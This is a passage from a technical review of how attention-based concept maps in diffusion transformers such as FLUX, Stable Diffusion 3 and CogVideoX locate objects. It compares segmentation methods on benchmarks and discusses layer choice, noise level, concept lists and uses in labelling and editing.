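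They fix this by adding more stop words and a few colours to the phrase. They then apply a softmax across all tokens at each patch, discard the stop words' maps and average the rest. A background patch can then match "with" or "to" instead of the object's name, so the stop words serve a similar purpose to the "background" and "sky" concepts in ConceptAttention. Like concept tokens, the phrase passes through a separate text branch that can't affect the picture, so attention weights aren't limited to the words of the prompt.

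The improvement on FLUX is large. The table compares these maps with the results of Helbling and colleagues, whose evaluation procedure Kukleva and colleagues followed.

| Maps from FLUX | ImageNet-Seg. mIoU | ImageNet-Seg. mAP | VOC (one class) mIoU | VOC (one class) mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 59.90 | 87.23 | 54.77 | 89.08 |
| Weights with stop words | 71.37 | 87.94 | 78.57 | 90.09 |
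| ConceptAttention | 71.04 | 90.45 | 76.45 | 90.19 |

The mIoU of the weights rises by 11.5 and 23.8 points, enough to exceed ConceptAttention's on both datasets. Their mAP rises by only about one point or less, so the processing mainly makes the scores easier to turn into masks.

The stop words may not explain the whole improvement. Kukleva and colleagues also gave the model a caption of the picture, and by default they average over all blocks instead of the last ten. In a separate test on 500 phrases, adding ten stop words and colours raised mIoU by only 3.0 points, from 49.3 to 52.3.

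### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test could get both kinds of map from a single pass, because the outputs are computed from the attention weights. The photograph, noise, prompt and concept list would then be identical. Both maps should also use the same background concepts or stop words, if any, and the same softmax across concepts.

The test should score each block separately. Using the same blocks for both maps shows which signal is better at a given depth, but favours the signal used to choose them. The test should therefore also choose the best blocks for each signal on one set of photographs and compare the results on another. It should include both directions of attention. Even the direction Seg4Diff uses, which compares patch queries with concept keys, doesn't require putting the concepts in the prompt, because the comparison can be made without adding the result to the patches.

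Existing comparisons meet only some of these conditions.

| Comparison | Generator | Blocks | Words | Noise level | Better mIoU or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helbling and colleagues, ablation | same | same, chosen for outputs | same | same | outputs |
| Kukleva and colleagues, Mochi | same | same, all blocks | same | same | weights |
| Kukleva and colleagues, FLUX | same family | different | different | different | weights |
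| Zhang and Zhang | same | not stated | not stated | not stated | depends on the model |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | different | different | possibly different | different | depends on the dataset |

The ablation on FLUX and the test on Mochi each compare attention weights with attention outputs using the same generator, blocks, words and noise level, but they give opposite results. On Mochi, Kukleva and colleagues changed only the kind of map in their procedure. The map's highest point fell on the right object for 68.9% of phrases with weights and 64.8% with outputs, a difference of about ten of the 244 annotated phrases.

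In this test, SAM 2, a trained segmentation model, draws the mask from the map's highest point alone, so the test doesn't measure how well the maps outline objects. The procedure was also designed for attention weights, and it doesn't give the attention outputs a list of the other concepts in the scene. The FLUX ablation instead favors the attention outputs, because of its choice of blocks and its direction of attention.

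Zhang and Zhang ran Seg4Diff and ConceptAttention on the same generators. On ImageNet-Segmentation, Seg4Diff scored 0.9 points of mIoU higher than ConceptAttention with Stable Diffusion 3 but 6.0 points lower with Stable Diffusion 3.5. On single-class VOC with Stable Diffusion 3.5, it scored 3.7 points lower. But on their images of lookalike objects, it scored higher with both generators.

Seg4Diff also had a higher mIoU than the raw attention maps in all three single-object tests, by 1.8, 4.0 and 9.9 points, but its mAP was 3.0 to 6.1 points lower. Choosing a good layer seems to give cleaner masks, while combining many layers may rank patches better by averaging out the errors of individual layers. A method could use different layers to find an object and to outline it.

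### AnchorDiff combines both signals

AnchorDiff (Zhang and Zhang, May 2026) uses attention weights from all layers to find one patch of the object, then spreads the label from that patch using patch-to-patch information from two layers.

The method runs the model twice midway through denoising. The first run is normal and records how the patches attend to one another and the resulting outputs. The second adds concept tokens, as in ConceptAttention, and records how much each concept attends to each patch. The patch with the highest weight becomes the anchor.

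AnchorDiff then links pairs of patches. Let $a_i$ be patch $i$'s row of attention weights over all patches, and $o_i$ its output. The strength of a link is

$$W_{ij}=\cos(o_i,o_j)\,G_{ij},$$

where the gate $G_{ij}$ is 1 if $\cos(a_i,a_j)$ is among the highest 2% of all pairs and 0 otherwise. On a grid of 64 × 64 patches, this leaves each patch with about 82 links on average. The anchor starts with a score of 1 and every other patch with 0. In each of 160 steps, every patch divides its score among the patches it links to, in proportion to the strength of the links. Patches that end up above the mean form the mask.

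The gate is necessary because similar animals have similar outputs. Suppose a picture has two lion patches and two tiger patches, with an output similarity of 0.79 within each animal and 0.67 between them, the averages that Zhang and Zhang measured. Without a gate, if the anchor is on the lion, the lion has 57% of the score after one step, 51% after two and 50.1% after three. After 160 steps the starting point no longer matters, so "lion" and "tiger" get the same map. With the gate, the average link strength is 0.101 within an object and 0.0004 between lookalikes.

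Zhang and Zhang tested each component with both generators on the lookalike images, again counting only the areas covered by the annotated objects.

| Version | SD3, mIoU | SD3.5, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-to-patch weights only | 34.6 | 29.9 |
| Without the gate | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| Without output similarity | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| Complete method | 64.1 | 68.9 |

The results depend mostly on attention weights, which determine both the anchor and the gate. Scores are very low without the gate, but this doesn't show that the outputs contain little information about objects. As the lion example shows, 160 steps of spreading would erase differences that a single comparison could still use. Removing the gate and spreading for only one or two steps would test the outputs more fairly.

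The choice of layers matters as much here as in Seg4Diff. In Stable Diffusion 3, layer 9 alone scored 55.3 and layer 18 alone scored 42.3, but together they scored 64.1, the same as the complete method. Among 28 pairs of promising layers in Stable Diffusion 3.5, scores ranged from 39.3 to 68.9. Zhang and Zhang chose the pairs using the same lookalike images as for the final scores, which probably makes those scores somewhat too high. They also give the pair for Stable Diffusion 3.5 as layers 10 and 23 in one place and layers 23 and 31 in another. The second pair has the published score of 68.9, and the first scored 67.3.

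On the standard single-object tests, AnchorDiff had the highest mIoU of the methods compared. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, it scored 77.3 on ImageNet-Segmentation, 5.3 points more than ConceptAttention on the same generator, and 81.5 on single-class VOC, 10.0 points more. Background concepts changed its ImageNet-Segmentation score by only about 0.2 points, so it doesn't need them. Each concept takes about half a second on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card.

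If the anchor, the single patch where the method starts, is on the wrong object, as it was for about one in ten concepts in the lookalike images, the method spreads the label over that object. If a picture shows two dogs far apart, the score may never reach the second one. Zhang and Zhang suggest using several anchors, but this would require estimating how many objects the picture contains.

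## How do layer, noise level and concept list change the map?

ConceptAttention's original scores all come from the last ten dual-stream blocks, an equal mixture of photograph and noise, and a short list of concepts for each image. Changing the concept list can make a large difference. When Baniecki and colleagues put all 20 VOC class names on the list, ConceptAttention's mIoU on single-class images was 64.5, about 12 points below the original 76.45. Their prompt and scoring also differed a little, so the list may not explain the whole drop.

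### Depth

Helbling and colleagues made a separate map from each dual-stream block of FLUX.1-schnell and scored it on ImageNet-Segmentation. Later blocks generally gave better maps, and averaging over all the blocks did better than any individual block. For their main tests they averaged only the last ten blocks, but they don't report how this compares with averaging over all of them.

Helbling and colleagues expected deeper layers to have "more refined representations", and the scores are consistent with this. But with depth, the patches have exchanged information with one another and with the prompt through more blocks, and the concept tokens have also collected more information from the image. They didn't test which of these changes matters. Blocking the concept tokens' access to the image in only the early blocks, then scoring the late blocks, would help separate them.

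The trend may not hold in other models. Zhang and Zhang scored each layer of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 by using that layer alone to build AnchorDiff's links between patches. In Stable Diffusion 3, layer 9 had the best mIoU on their lookalike images, at 55.3, while the last layer scored 16.7. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, layers 9, 10 and 11 scored 15.1, 53.7 and 24.4, and the last two layers scored 16.5 and 61.0.

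Adding layers didn't reliably help either. Zhang and Zhang sampled 20 combinations of four good layers for each model. The best combination scored higher than their chosen pair in Stable Diffusion 3 (66.8 against 64.1) but lower in Stable Diffusion 3.5 (61.2 against 68.9). These scores measure how well a layer links patches of the same object, not the quality of a concept map, but they are still a reason to retest the layers before using "the last ten" on a different generator.

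### Noise

Helbling and colleagues also varied how much noise they added to the photographs. Scores peaked in the middle of the noise schedule or slightly towards its cleaner end, not at the cleanest input, even though noise destroys information. The researchers chose step 500 of 1,000.

In this test, Helbling and colleagues number the steps from 0 (pure noise) to 900 (almost clean), the reverse of $t$ in the mixing rule. Step 500 is the same mixture in either direction, but step 300 is 70% noise on their scale and would be 30% if numbered in the direction of $t$. Baniecki and colleagues write that they follow the original and use "step 2 of 4". The four steps of FLUX.1-schnell start at 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% noise, so step 2 matches the original's 50% only if they count from zero.

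Helbling and colleagues add noise because the model was trained on noisy input, but they don't explain why intermediate noise levels work best. One possible reason is that the network's task changes with the noise level. When the latent is 95% photograph, the network has to pick out a faint noise pattern, and the texture around each patch may be enough for that. When it is 95% noise, the dog in the photograph is barely recognisable. Halfway between, the outlines are still visible but the network has to fill in the details, and identifying the object as a dog helps with that.

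Another possible reason is specific to FLUX.1-schnell. In a four-step run, this model never processes a latent with less than 25% noise, so a nearly clean photograph is unlike its usual input. Repeating the test on FLUX.1-dev, which takes many more steps, would show whether the peak at middle noise levels is more general.

Methods also differ in how they reach a middle noise level. MAVISEG averages over three noise levels. For photographs, Zhang and Zhang use inversion, running the sampler backwards from the photograph towards noise. This avoids the variation between random draws of noise, but it takes several passes through the network, and the result isn't a simple mixture of photograph and random noise. They don't compare the two approaches.

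### How other words change a map

A new word on the list affects the existing maps in two ways. The first is the softmax across concepts. Within one block, adding a concept lowers the score of every other concept $c$ at patch $i$ by a factor that depends on how well the new word matches that patch:

$$S'_{c}(i)=S_{c}(i)\,\bigl(1-S'_{\text{new}}(i)\bigr).$$

Suppose "dog" scores 0.9 on a dog's face and 0.7 on its back. If the user adds "wolf", and it scores 0.6 on the face and 0.1 on the back, the scores for "dog" fall to 0.36 and 0.63. The face now ranks below the back, although the dot products for "dog" have not changed.

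A longer list can also improve a map. In the earlier example, a patch of sky scored 0.88 for "dog" because the only alternative was "grass". If the user adds "sky" and its dot product with this patch is 3, the score for "dog" drops to 0.06.

Adding a concept to the list can reverse the order of two existing concepts at a patch when the maps are averaged over blocks. Within one block the order stays the same, because the softmax shrinks both concepts by the same factor. Suppose one block gives a patch 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and another gives 0.2 and 0.8. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45, so the patch counts as dog. If the user then adds "sofa", and it takes 0.6 of the total in the first block and nothing in the second, the averages become 0.28 for "dog", 0.42 for "cat" and 0.30 for "sofa", so the patch counts as cat.

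The second way is attention between concept tokens, which Helbling and colleagues kept because it improved segmentation in their tests. Suppose "dog" puts 0.8 of its attention on the image patches and 0.2 on its own token. If "wolf" is added to the list and its key matches the query for "dog" equally well, the weights become 0.67 on the patches and 0.17 on each of the two tokens. The concept vector for "dog" now contains less information from the patches and some of the value vector of "wolf". This vector also updates the "dog" token, which changes its query in the next block. Because this changes the dot products themselves, it can reverse the order of two existing concepts even within one block.

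Implementations of ConceptAttention can differ even when the concept list contains only the object's name. With such a list, Zhang and Zhang report an mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation of 54.7 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 55.2 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, three to four points lower than without the softmax. A softmax over a single concept gives a blank map, which couldn't score that high, so they must have normalised the scores in some other way, but they don't describe how.

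### Averaging over shorter lists

Baniecki and colleagues call context dependence the main limitation of ConceptAttention and note that the method's published version already discusses it. Their remedy, Meta-ConceptAttention (May 2026), averages a concept's score over many shorter lists. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort among the players. Each player's share is the average change in the result when that player joins, taken over all possible orders of adding the players one at a time.

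In Meta-ConceptAttention, the players are the concepts, and the result is one concept's score at one patch. "Dog" has no score until it joins, so its Shapley value is simply the average of its scores with different sets of competitors. If $d$ is the number of concepts, $B$ the fixed background words and $\bar z_k$ the dot product for concept $k$ averaged over the blocks, the value for concept $i$ is

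$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|}}\cdot\frac{e^{\bar z_i}}{e^{\bar z_i}+\sum_{k\in S\cup B}e^{\bar z_k}} .$$

$N$ is the set of all concepts, and $S$ runs over the possible sets of competitors. Each size of $S$ gets the same total weight, $1/d$, divided equally among the sets of that size.

Suppose the concept list is "dog", "wolf" and "sofa", plus one background word. On the dog's face, the values of $e^{\bar z}$ are 8 for "dog", 6 for "wolf", 1 for "sofa" and 1 for the background word. On the dog's back, they are 4, 1, 1 and 1.

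| Competitors of "dog" | Weight | Score on the face | Score on the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Wolf | 1/6 | 8/15 = 0.53 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Sofa | 1/6 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Wolf and sofa | 1/3 | 8/16 = 0.50 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Weighted average | | 0.69 | 0.68 |

With the full list, the dog's face scores lower than its back because "wolf" competes for the face. In the average, the two scores are almost equal, so one threshold can more easily capture the whole dog.

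We can also calculate from the same numbers how much each word affects the map for "dog". Adding "wolf" changes the score on the face by −0.36 without "sofa" on the list and by −0.30 with it, or −0.33 on average. The average effect of "sofa" is −0.06. Adding these two average effects to 0.89, the score with no competitors, gives exactly the full-list score of 0.50. Baniecki and colleagues call such effects directional, because "wolf" can affect "dog" more than "dog" affects "wolf". In this method they are never positive, since adding a word to a softmax can only lower the scores of the others.

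The method needs only one pass through FLUX.1. With 20 concepts, each one has 524,288 possible sets of competitors. The dot products are the same for every set, so the program only repeats the softmax. For up to 24 concepts, this takes seconds on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

With this shortcut, Meta-ConceptAttention corrects only for the softmax. Each concept keeps the vector computed with the full list, so "wolf" still influences the vector for "dog" through attention in the subsets without "wolf". A more complete version could store the patches' keys, values and outputs, which don't depend on the concepts, and rerun only the concept tokens for a sample of shorter lists.

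### Results with long lists

Baniecki and colleagues compared ConceptAttention and Meta-ConceptAttention on FLUX.1-schnell. The concept list contained five background words and either all 20 VOC classes or 20 COCO classes. Each cell of the table shows the results for the two methods in that order, in percent.

| Test | Images | Accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, one class | 927 | 83.2 → 90.3 | 64.5 → 76.8 | 87.8 → 90.8 |
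| VOC, several classes | 522 | 61.2 → 80.3 | 47.6 → 55.3 | 62.2 → 66.3 |
| COCO, one class | 1,638 | 85.2 → 88.9 | 65.6 → 72.0 | 89.9 → 90.9 |
| COCO, several classes | 3,022 | 57.2 → 70.6 | 35.0 → 39.0 | 42.3 → 43.9 |

Averaging improves every score. On single-class VOC images, it reaches 76.8, close to the 76.45 that ConceptAttention originally scored with a short list, so averaging seems to recover roughly what was lost by using the long list. As in earlier comparisons, mIoU rises much more than mAP, so most of the benefit appears when the saliency scores are converted into a mask.

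The improvement may not come entirely from the Shapley value. Meta-ConceptAttention also averages the dot products over the blocks before the softmax, while ConceptAttention averages the scores after it. Averaging after the softmax is itself a source of context dependence, as the sofa example shows. The comparison doesn't include a version with the new order but without the Shapley value, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

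For images with several classes, some of the gain must come from something other than the Shapley value, which never changes which listed class ranks highest at a patch. If "dog" has a larger averaged dot product than "wolf", it also scores higher against any given set of competitors. The top-ranked class can therefore differ from ConceptAttention's only because the order of averaging changed or because an object class now scores higher than a background word.

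The second explanation fits the VOC results. Accuracy, which here counts only pixels that belong to a listed object, rises by 19.1 points, while mIoU, which also penalises object labels on the background, rises by only 7.7. If averaging raises the class scores but leaves the scores of the background words unchanged, more patches will get an object label, some correctly and some incorrectly. Baniecki and colleagues don't state how they score the background words in this test.

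They also varied the number of added concepts, on these two datasets and on ImageNet-Segmentation, and repeated the test with three changes to the set-up:

- a prompt that names the concepts, instead of an empty one
- only the last five dual-stream blocks, instead of ten
- no attention between concept tokens

On average, ConceptAttention's scores fell as the concept list grew, while Meta-ConceptAttention's stayed level or rose. Turning off attention between concepts widened the gap between the methods. Such attention might protect ConceptAttention from some of the harm of a long list, but the gap could also have widened because Meta-ConceptAttention's scores improved. Baniecki and colleagues summarise these tests mainly as an overall trend and don't discuss the effects of the prompt or the number of blocks separately.

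### Lookalike objects

Concept leakage is harder to remove by changing the list, because it can come from real similarity between objects. Zhang and Zhang built the Multi-Concept Confusion Dataset to measure it. Each of the 1,272 images shows two or three similar objects, such as an apple, a tomato and an orange. Some images come from the web, and others were generated with FLUX.1-dev and two versions of Seedream. A vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL) located each object, SAM 2 outlined it, and the researchers inspected the resulting masks by hand.

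Their measure of leakage, the non-target activation ratio, excludes the background. It divides the map's total score on the wrong objects by its total score on all annotated objects. If the map for "lion" adds up to 80 on the lion and 20 on the tiger, the ratio is 20%.

A map that covers all the objects evenly has an average ratio of 50% in images with two objects and 67% in images with three. The dataset has 2,842 image-concept pairs, which implies 974 images with two objects and 298 with three. An even map would therefore average about 55% overall.

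| Method | Generator | Leakage (lower is better) | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | SDXL | 50.7 | 24.5 | 64.1 |
| Raw attention | SD3 | 32.5 | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| Raw attention | SD3.5 | 28.5 | 28.4 | 88.1 |
| ConceptAttention | SD3 | 33.0 | 38.2 | 80.6 |
| ConceptAttention | SD3.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 88.7 |
| Seg4Diff | SD3 | 22.5 | 44.6 | 82.1 |
| Seg4Diff | SD3.5 | 19.1 | 46.6 | 84.2 |
| AnchorDiff | SD3 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 87.3 |
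| AnchorDiff | SD3.5 | 12.2 | 68.9 | 89.4 |

All three columns count only the annotated objects. DAAM's maps barely distinguish the lookalikes. ConceptAttention's maps distinguish them much better, but leak about as much as raw attention from the same generator and more than Seg4Diff's. AnchorDiff's maps leak least, although Zhang and Zhang chose its layers using these same images.

ConceptAttention's mAP with Stable Diffusion 3.5 is 0.7 points below AnchorDiff's, but its mIoU is 28.9 points lower. Its maps therefore usually score the right object above the lookalike, but its masks fail to separate the two. Suppose a lion and a tiger each cover a tenth of the picture, and the map for "lion" gives the lion 0.9, the tiger 0.5 and everything else 0.05. The lion's pixels score highest, but the map's mean is 0.18, so a mask thresholded at the mean includes both animals.

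Listing both names and giving each patch its highest-scoring label would avoid this error, as long as "tiger" scores higher than "lion" on the tiger. Zhang and Zhang report that the softmax across concepts reduces leakage, but some remains between similar objects. They don't measure these two cases separately or state which words shared a list in their main test.

### Synonyms, phrases, attributes and absent objects

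The benchmarks leave out many kinds of words that a user might want to map, including synonyms. If "dog" and "puppy" have the same dot product at a patch, the softmax gives them equal scores, so adding "puppy" can nearly halve the score for "dog". A user could add the two maps or leave one word out. Averaging over shorter lists should also reduce the effect, because the lists that contain "dog" but not "puppy" carry half of the total weight.

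ConceptAttention requires a single token for each concept, so phrases are a problem. Baniecki and colleagues kept only the 3,535 of the 4,276 ImageNet-Segmentation photographs that have single-token class names, so their results don't cover longer names. For CLIP-type models, they measured how pairs of tokens such as "black" and "dog" jointly affect the match between a text and an image patch, but they didn't extend this to phrases in FLUX.1.

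There is even less evidence for attributes. The masks in these benchmarks outline objects and surroundings, so they can't show whether a map for "red" or "wooden" covers the right places. Kukleva and colleagues found that attention for some colour words is spread almost evenly, which is a reason for caution, although their finding concerns attention weights rather than outputs.

The long VOC list is the closest test of absent objects, because on an image with one class, the other 19 names usually refer to nothing in the picture. ConceptAttention's lower score in this setting suggests that absent words can damage the map of an object that is present. In images with several classes, pixels that the method assigns to an absent class also lower the mIoU. Neither result measures how often a map for an absent object looks convincing.

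Masks are usually made by keeping the patches that score above the mean, but this method can't show that an object is absent. Suppose "zebra" scores between 0.001 and 0.003 everywhere in a picture of a kitchen. Some patches are still above the mean, so the method outlines a "zebra". Many programs also stretch the scores to the range 0 to 1 for display, so the brightest patch looks like as strong a match as it would in a picture of a real zebra. The outline is therefore useful only if the user has confirmed that the object is there.

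### Settings to fix and report

The next table lists the choices that someone would need to know to reproduce a map, with examples from the published tests.

| Setting | What to report | Published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Exact model and version | FLUX.1-schnell; Stable Diffusion 3 Medium; Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
| Blocks | Block numbers, and whether they start at zero or one | 9 to 18, counting from zero |
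| Noise | Percentage of noise, how it was added, random seed and number of draws | 50% random noise; midpoint of an inversion |
| Prompt | Full text, or that it was empty | "a dog, a tree"; empty |
| Concept list | Every word, including background words | One class plus background; 20 classes plus five background words |
| Attention between concepts | On or off | On |
| Order of operations | Softmax before or after averaging over blocks | Before in ConceptAttention; after in Meta-ConceptAttention |
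| Mask | Threshold, or label with the highest score | Mean of the map; highest score |
| Scoring | Which pixels count, and how the background enters | Whole image; annotated objects only |

It also helps to recompute the map with a few different concept lists and noise samples. If adding "sofa" to the list moves the dog's outline, a single map makes that outline look more precise than it is.

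## Do the maps work on other models, and what are they used for?

ConceptAttention was developed on FLUX.1. In the ICML version of their paper, Helbling and colleagues also apply it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, which needs only a few denoising steps, and to the video generator CogVideoX. All three models have joint attention, which the method depends on.

### What a model has to provide

Concept vectors require text tokens to have queries, which joint attention provides. The concept token also needs weights to update it from block to block, and it can use the prompt's weights if it starts as the same kind of vector as the prompt's words. Finally, the concept vectors and patch outputs must be comparable, which is plausible when both consist mainly of the same patches' values.

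The video generator Wan2.1 uses cross-attention, like the older U-Nets, so it can't produce concept vectors. In *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore mapped only words from the prompt on this model. They used a part-of-speech tagger to find the verbs in 504 video captions, and it found none in 11. Limiting the maps to prompt words may be unnecessary for raw attention maps, if new words can be tested in Wan2.1 as easily as in a U-Net.

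The method seems to transfer well between image generators with joint attention. In Zhang and Zhang's test on ImageNet-Segmentation, its mIoU was about the same with Stable Diffusion 3.5 as with FLUX.1.

### Video and GramCol

Helbling and colleagues averaged the CogVideoX maps over the frames, so the result can show where a concept appears in a clip but not when it appears.

Jun and colleagues make a separate map for each frame with a method called GramCol. It keeps ConceptAttention's concept tokens but doesn't compare the patches with the concept vector. Instead, in each frame and attention head, it finds the patch $s$ whose query best matches the concept's key, and compares every patch's output with the output of that patch:

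$$s=\arg\max_p\, q_p\cdot k_c,\qquad \text{score}_i=o_i\cdot o_s .$$

Jun and colleagues argue that comparing patches with patches is more reliable than comparing patches with words. In a few heads of CogVideoX-5B, ConceptAttention gave the highlighted region negative scores, although these heads had little effect on the averaged map. GramCol also doesn't need a softmax across concepts, so a patch can score high for both "leg" and "walking", and the method works with a single concept.

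The result depends on choosing a patch on the right object. Jun and colleagues checked two objects per video in VSPW, a collection of labelled videos, and found that the patch was on the right object about 95% of the time. They then compared segmentation methods on 343 VSPW videos with 124 classes, giving each one a list of concepts.

| Maps from CogVideoX-5B | mIoU | Consistency over 8 frames | Consistency over 16 frames |
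|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 16.8 | 71.5 | 59.1 |
| ConceptAttention | 25.0 | 80.4 | 72.1 |
| GramCol | 28.9 | 75.2 | 66.0 |

GramCol has the highest mIoU. It replaces the concept vector with the output of one well-chosen patch, so this result fits the idea that a concept vector mainly serves as a sample of image content. ConceptAttention's labels are steadier over time, perhaps because GramCol chooses a new patch in every frame. Both score far below VidSegDiff, a dedicated segmentation method that reaches 60.6 with the much older Stable Diffusion 2.1, though its evaluation uses the correct labels for the first frame.

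GramCol selects layers without masks. It treats the attention weights as the probabilities that a random walker moves from one token to another. The largest eigenvalue of the attention matrix is always 1, and the second-largest, $\lambda_2$, is high if the walker tends to stay within one group of tokens for a long time. In the earlier example with two dog patches and two grass patches, $\lambda_2$ is 0.8, and it would be 0 if every patch attended equally to all four. Jun and colleagues average $\lambda_2$ over the heads and keep the CogVideoX layers where the average exceeds 0.7, which are 21 of the 42 layers in the 5B model. But a high value doesn't guarantee useful groups, since a layer in which every patch attended only to itself would have a $\lambda_2$ of 1.

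For motion words such as "walking", Jun and colleagues' motion maps (IMAP) also use selected heads, the five in each layer whose patch outputs differ most between frames relative to the variation within each frame. OpenAI's o3-pro, a language model that accepts images, graded the maps for 504 real clips on five criteria, such as whether the map highlights the moving parts at the right time. With CogVideoX-5B, IMAP averaged 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.45 for ConceptAttention and 0.36 for raw attention. According to *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, o3-pro's average grades correlated at 0.75 with those of five human observers.

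Most of IMAP's lead comes from selecting layers and heads. GramCol with all layers and heads scored 0.41, below ConceptAttention. Jun and colleagues don't report ConceptAttention with the same selected heads, so we can't tell whether GramCol itself is better for motion. The number of heads also matters a lot, since using three or ten instead of five lowered the score to 0.49. ConceptAttention's results on the smaller CogVideoX and on HunyuanVideo, another generator, are less useful because they are identical on all five criteria, which is probably a copying error.

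### Newer image generators

There seem to be no published maps based on attention outputs for FLUX.2, Qwen-Image or Z-Image. The closest work concerns a different family of generators, which build a picture by predicting it at increasingly high resolutions. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, measure how much a concept's words contribute to the attention output at each position:

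$$\text{score}_i=\Bigl\lVert\sum_{j\in c}a_{ij}\,v_j\Bigr\rVert .$$

Here $c$ is the set of the concept's tokens, and the vector inside the bars joins the results from all heads. A word scores high at a position that attends to it strongly and receives a long value vector from it. Jiang and colleagues average these scores over many prompts. The averages show which layers, resolutions and grid positions usually carry a concept, but not the outline of an object in a single picture.

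The scores can be used to remove unwanted content. On the generator Infinity, replacing the prompt with a neutral one at the 5% of positions with the highest scores reduced detections of nudity from 211 to 55 over 4,703 test prompts. But image quality on ordinary prompts got worse. FID, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, rose from 29.3 to 52.4.

*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) describes Z-Image as a single-stream transformer with a separate text projection layer. ConceptAttention would need only small changes for such a model. A concept token would pass through the text projection and then use the weights that text and image share. It would still attend to the image patches without the patches attending to it. If a block runs attention and its feed-forward network in parallel, as FLUX.1's single-stream blocks do, the concept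 token would get one combined update instead of two. Patches and concept tokens would also share an output projection, so it would make sense to compare their vectors both before and after that projection.

FLUX.1 itself would be convenient for testing these changes, because the concept tokens could continue from its 19 dual-stream blocks into its 38 single-stream blocks. The single-stream blocks contain information about objects. Akarken and colleagues trained a decoder to segment VOC photographs from FLUX.1-dev features, and it reached an mIoU of 50.2 with single-stream features and 40.5 with dual-stream ones. The original method averages over the last ten dual-stream blocks, which is impossible on FLUX.2 because it has only eight by default.

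### Language models as text encoders

FLUX.2 puts each prompt into a fixed template that begins with general instructions, then encodes it with Mistral-3, a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that 92% of the attention from patches to text goes to the template, leaving little for the words of the prompt. The word "that" in the instructions received the most attention of any token in a third of the places measured. The pattern is similar in Qwen-Image, but the attention concentrates on a single delimiter.

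A raw map of what patches draw from words would therefore have only a weak signal. ConceptAttention avoids part of this problem because its concept tokens don't attend to the prompt or the template. But the patches do, so their outputs contain the template's values. If the template adds the same vector $t$ to every patch output, the score for concept $c$ changes by $t\cdot o_c$ at every patch. This amount can differ between concepts, so the softmax doesn't cancel it, and one concept could score highest at patches across the whole picture. Subtracting the average patch output before scoring would remove the shift, but also information about which concepts match the picture best overall.

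Choosing the starting vector is also difficult because a language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so its vector for "dog" depends on the template and any words before it. Encoding "dog" on its own could give a vector unlike any that the image generator was trained on. It would probably be better to encode "dog" inside the usual template and keep only the vectors for the word itself. If the word has several vectors, the algorithm also needs a rule for combining them.

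Some systems also rewrite the prompt. SANA-Video uses the language model Gemma 2 with instructions to add visual detail, so "a cat sleeping" might become a long description of a white cat on a windowsill. Jun and colleagues could not make maps for this model because they couldn't tell which text vectors belonged to which of the user's words.

### Labelling synthetic images

The best-measured practical use of concept maps is labelling generated images so they can be used to train other vision models. MMDiff, by Akarken and colleagues, feeds the maps and other features from FLUX.1-dev into a trained decoder. For segmentation, the concepts are general words such as "object" and "background", and the decoder assigns the actual classes.

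Akarken and colleagues tested the parts of MMDiff on real photographs with known labels. The first three rows of the table use features from a single denoising step.

| Input to the decoder | mIoU on VOC |
|---|---|
| Single-stream features | 50.20 |
| The same, with averaged raw attention maps | 58.31 |
| The same, with concept maps | 63.77 |
| Features from four steps, with concept maps | 78.90 |

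Concept maps add 13.6 points to the single-step features, 5.5 more than raw attention maps do. The raw maps average over all words in the prompt, including articles and punctuation, so part of the difference comes from the choice of words. Akarken and colleagues attribute a gain of 28.7 points to using several steps, but this compares the last row with the first, so it includes the effect of the concept maps. The extra steps add 15.1 points over the third row. Without a test of four steps and no concept maps, it isn't clear how much the maps contribute to the four-step system.

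For the labelling test, Akarken and colleagues added features from DINOv3, a newer version of the vision network DINO. They generated images with FLUX, labelled them with MMDiff and trained a separate segmentation model on the labelled images. It scored 78.9 on VOC, compared with 75.2 for a model trained on labels from DINOv3 alone and 84.8 for one trained on real data. A model trained first on the synthetic images and then on real ones scored 87.8. The complete system produces useful labels, but these results don't isolate the contribution of the concept maps.

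### Masks for local editing

An image editor can use a map to limit where a picture changes. In a simple version, it keeps the edited latent inside the mask $m$ and the original latent outside it:

$$z \leftarrow m\,z_{\text{edited}}+(1-m)\,z_{\text{original}} .$$

If the mask for a cat misses its tail, replacing the cat with a dog may leave the tail behind. If the mask spreads onto the sofa, the sofa may change too.

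Helbling and colleagues name editing as an application of ConceptAttention, but several recent editing methods use attention weights instead of attention outputs. *SAM-Flow* (2026) builds its masks from image-to-text attention in FLUX, and from both image-to-text and text-to-image attention in Stable Diffusion 3. It uses words for both the source and the target so that the mask covers both objects, which matters when a large dog replaces a small cat. It also uses a "scout" image to help find the area to edit, but this image doesn't enter the final calculation.

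*Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) also starts from attention weights, but describes the resulting masks as "fundamentally limited in capturing semantic cues", so it refines them with the feature vectors of the image tokens. The method is closer to ConceptAttention because both use the content of the patches as well as the attention weights.

These methods show that internal maps can guide edits, but they don't show what ConceptAttention would add. A direct test would run the same editor with masks from attention weights, attention outputs and an ordinary segmentation model, then measure both the success of the edit and the unwanted changes elsewhere. *DecFlowEdit* (2026) includes masks from a segmentation model in its comparison. A vision-language model names the object to change, and SAM 3, a trained segmentation model, outlines it.

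### Checking whether an object appeared

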